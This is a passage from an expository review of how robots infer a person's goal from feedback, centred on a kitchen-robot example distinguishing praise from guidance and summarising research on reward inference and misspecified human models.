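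If g is the proportion of signals that are guidance, the probability of baking after one +1 is 0.1 + 0.8g. At 50% guidance this is 0.5, so the robot learns nothing about the goal from the press. Above 50%, the press is evidence for baking, and a robot that assumes it is praise moves its belief in the wrong direction. A robot can learn as much from a teacher who always guides as from one who always judges past actions, provided it knows which the teacher is doing.

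Repetition makes the retrospective robot's mistake worse. After three such presses at the same point, it gives baking a probability of about 0.1%. The correct probability is 28% if the teacher chooses afresh each time whether to guide or judge, with a 40% chance of guiding. It is 40% if the teacher always guides or always judges at this point, because the later presses mostly repeat the information in the first.

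A robot that allows for guidance learns less from a press when the teacher never guides. If the teacher wants tidying and only judges past actions, a robot that assumes 40% guidance will be 58% sure of tidying after one press, while one that assumes no guidance will be 90% sure.

### What could separate praise from guidance?

If the teacher also points at the bowl, and this raises the probability of guidance from 40% to 90%, the probability of baking becomes 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. To justify that increase, teachers would have to point at the bowl 13.5 times as often when guiding as when judging. A cue only twice as common with guidance would raise the probability of guidance to 57% and of baking to 56%.

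Pointing also identifies the next action. If the robot couldn't tell which action the teacher was suggesting, guidance wouldn't help it choose between the goals, since each goal has some good next action. With 40% guidance, the probability of baking would be 0.32, and it could never exceed 0.5 however often the teacher guided.

Tone of voice might provide a similar cue, as Knox and colleagues suggested but did not test. A glance at the bowl could work like pointing, and a press after a long pause might be more likely to be guidance. Timing sometimes helped reveal people's goals in the shape-sorting experiment, but that involved physical corrections, not praise. If criticism is partly about the future, as Thomaz and colleagues argued, the robot could also assume a different proportion of guidance for criticism than for praise.

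Without such a cue, the robot may not be able to tell which reading the teacher intends, even after seeing the same situation many times. Suppose the teacher sends +1 on 42% of the times the robot puts the flour back. A teacher who wants baking and guides 40% of the time would produce this pattern, and so would one who wants tidying and guides 60% of the time.

The robot can learn more when both readings agree. When it has just taken the bowl and is about to add flour, both actions are right for baking and wrong for tidying. A +1 here is nine times as likely if the teacher wants baking, whichever action it is about, so it raises the probability of baking from 42% to 87%. The robot also learns something about how this person teaches, because the probability that the earlier press was guidance rises from 40% to 75%.

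### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general way to model human feedback. The designer lists the options the person could have chosen and specifies which robot behaviour each option stands for. This second part is called the grounding. If c is an option and ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for, the probability of the person choosing c is

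exp(β r(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β r(ψ(c′))) over all the options c′

where r is the reward the person has in mind and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. With two options, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a difference in reward of about 2.2 when β is 1.

An off switch shows why the grounding matters. Pressing it stands for everything the robot has done so far followed by staying still, while leaving the robot alone stands for the path it was going to follow. If the person presses the switch, the robot should conclude that its plan was worse than stopping, so it reads the press as feedback about its future actions.

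For reward and punishment, however, Jeon and colleagues let +1 stand for the robot's own trajectory and −1 for the trajectory the person expected. The kitchen robot would count the teacher's +1 in favour of putting the flour away. A designer could use the same formula with +1 standing for taking the bowl, but would have to know when to use each reading.

The paper comes closer to inferring a teacher's meaning in its treatment of people who can choose between several types of feedback. It gives the probability of a signal as

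the sum over types of P(signal | type, reward) × P(type | reward)

The kitchen calculation has the same form, with judgement and guidance as the types. The second factor can depend on the goal. This makes sense here because a teacher who wants a cake has more reason to give guidance just after the flour is put back than one who wants a tidy kitchen.

Jeon and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated person who could either correct a robot's path across a grid or turn it off. In one grid, every possible correction went through lava. A robot that considered the person's decision not to correct it became more confident that lava was bad. Robots that reasoned this way generally did better on new grids, but when the simulated person chose between types of feedback at random, assuming that the choice was deliberate made the robots do considerably worse.

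The same reasoning could apply to Sophie's players who had both a reward button and a guidance click. Using the reward button when they could have clicked would suggest that they meant a judgement, but only if they remembered the click and chose carefully. The experiments involved no human participants, so they can't show how often people choose carefully enough for this to help.

### Learning how a particular person teaches

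Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot keep a joint belief b over the goal θ and the person's teaching strategy φ. After the person takes action u in state x, the robot updates it by

new b(θ, φ) ∝ old b(θ, φ) × P(u | x, θ, φ)

In one example, a robot sorts screws into short and long. The person points to one short screw, but the robot doesn't know whether they picked it at random or because it is near the boundary between short and long. The robot could infer much more about where the boundary lies if it knew the person had chosen a screw near it.

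Across 100,000 simulated users, the joint belief led to fewer sorting errors than assuming either strategy for everyone. Even when 90% of users pointed near the boundary but the robot initially thought both strategies were equally likely, its performance approached that of a robot that knew each user's strategy. A robot that kept the 50–50 assumption throughout did worse than one that always assumed the more common strategy.

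This is encouraging for the kitchen robot, which could treat judging and guiding as two strategies. But Losey and O'Malley assume that each person's strategy stays the same, whereas the teacher may praise one action and guide the next a few seconds later. To handle such changes, they suggest gradually forgetting old evidence or modelling how people switch strategies.

Other researchers don't assume that the robot knows what every signal means. *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011) describes a learner that starts with some known signs and works out the meaning of new ones as it learns the task. The learner also estimates the teacher's protocol, meaning how they give feedback, as the survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains. The 2011 paper's results came from computer simulations.

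Jonathan Grizou's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, extends this approach to signals that could mean either "correct" and "incorrect" or directions such as "left" and "right". The robot works out what every signal would have meant under each possible task, then favours the task that best explains the whole interaction.

Suppose the kitchen teacher says "ba" after the robot takes the bowl and after it adds eggs to the bowl, and "do" after it puts the flour away and after it puts the eggs in the oven. If the goal is baking, "ba" always follows a right action and "do" always follows a wrong one. If the goal is tidying, "do" would have to mean "right" for the flour and "wrong" for the eggs in the oven. Each word has a consistent meaning if the goal is baking, so the robot favours that goal.

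The eggs in the oven are essential because they are wrong for either goal. Without them, baking with "ba" meaning "right" would fit exactly as well as tidying with "ba" meaning "wrong". The kitchen robot has a similar difficulty when it can't tell whether its teacher wants baking and often gives guidance, or wants tidying and mostly judges past actions.

The first demonstration, which Grizou describes on his website, *We are our choices*, used a pick-and-place robot that had to identify the arrangement of cubes a person had in mind. In later work, the signals came from electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through the scalp. In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014) used both synthetic and real EEG data and found that the machine needed to consider its uncertainty about both the task and the signals to plan efficiently.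 Their method assumes that the person and the machine have the same expectations about the possible tasks and signal meanings.

*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, by the same researchers, presents a method for controlling an agent with brain signals without first calibrating the system. Grizou's thesis includes a study with several human subjects, so the approach has been tested beyond simulation. These experiments show that a machine can learn what unfamiliar signals mean. They don't settle whether it could follow a teacher who switches between using +1 as praise and as guidance, because that signal has no fixed meaning to learn.

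*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* studies a narrower problem, in simulation and on a real robot. The robot can detect a gesture such as pointing but doesn't know which action it refers to. It does know that an instruction applies to the current situation, and it can learn what the gesture means from a separate reward or evaluative feedback. The kitchen robot has only the +1 and doesn't know which moment it applies to.

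### How much harm can a wrong model do?

A robot can learn a great deal from an irrational person if it knows how that person is irrational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that made the usual assumption of noisy rationality. Using the wrong model made reward inference much worse, and this mattered far more than which kind of irrationality the person had. This result supports modelling guidance explicitly instead of treating it as careless feedback.

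*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. For example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both may conclude that they like flashy packaging.

Simulated people demonstrated paths across four grids containing lava. Each person chose the best path from their own list, while the robot assumed they were choosing from a different list. The table gives the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's list.

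| Robot's list compared with the person's | Who had the best path on their list | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the person's options missing | Both | 0.04 |
| Extra options added | Both | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Both | −0.001 |
| Extra options added | Robot only | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some added | Robot only | 2.059 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. But the worst case in the bottom row lost 24.7. This kind of failure can happen when the person's best available path is the worst one on the robot's list. The robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, it inferred that someone who was trying to avoid lava wanted a long path with a lot of lava.

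Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options. By analogy, the kitchen robot should include guidance among the possible meanings of a +1, even if the designer thinks guidance is rare. But their experiments don't test this, because the robot always knew which path the person was showing it and could be wrong only about which other paths the person had considered.

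Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions are continuous, a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. The construction is contrived, since the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions at precisely the actions in the data.

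They also prove a more reassuring result. If θ* is the true set of numbers describing the reward and θ̃ is the robot's estimate, then under certain conditions

expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. The constant c depends on how strongly the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward changes. Under these conditions, improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

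Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of people who were short-sighted, had false beliefs about how the world worked or were still learning the task. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers made the model more like these players, the inferred reward became more accurate. However, they combined the ten people's play into a single policy, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles differences between individuals.

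The reassuring result may not apply to a teacher who mixes praise and guidance. Let θ be how much more the teacher wants baking than tidying. If 40% of signals are guidance, a simple model of the probability of a +1 after the robot puts the flour back is

0.6/(1 + e^θ) + 0.4/(1 + e^−θ)

As θ rises, this probability falls towards 0.4 and levels off. The proof requires the logarithm of the probability to keep curving downwards, but when the probability levels off above 0, its logarithm levels off too. The robot might still infer the goal well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

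Research on reward inference has continued. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Hong and colleagues, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) is about choosing what to ask people when the reward is underspecified. A well-chosen question, such as which of two clips the teacher prefers, could let the kitchen robot learn the goal without interpreting the +1.

None of the experiments by Chan, Freedman, Hong and their colleagues on wrong human models tests a mistake about which action a signal refers to. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues' simulated cars, which did worse when their estimate of how late the experts had intervened was less accurate. But those cars were choosing between past moments, and they also had the experts' actions to copy.
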